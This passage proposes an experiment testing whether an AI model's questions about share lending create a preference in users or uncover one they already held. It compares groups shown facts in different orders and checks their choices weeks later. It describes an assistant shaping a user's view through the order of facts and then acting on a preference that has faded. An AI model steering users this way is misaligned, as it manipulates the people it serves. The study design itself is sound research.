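No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an assistant's questions create a view or uncover one the user already held. Such an experiment would need three randomly assigned groups. The assistant would ask the first group nothing about share lending. It would give the other two the same facts and ask for a preference, but one group would read about the extra income first and the other about the risk first. Some weeks later, everyone would choose between real funds on a website that had no access to the saved answers.

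If people already had a view, the order of the facts should make little difference, and all three groups should choose alike. If the second and third groups still differed a few weeks later, each in the direction of the facts it had read first, the assistant would have created a lasting preference. If they differed at first but chose alike by then, the preference would have faded while the assistant went on acting on it.
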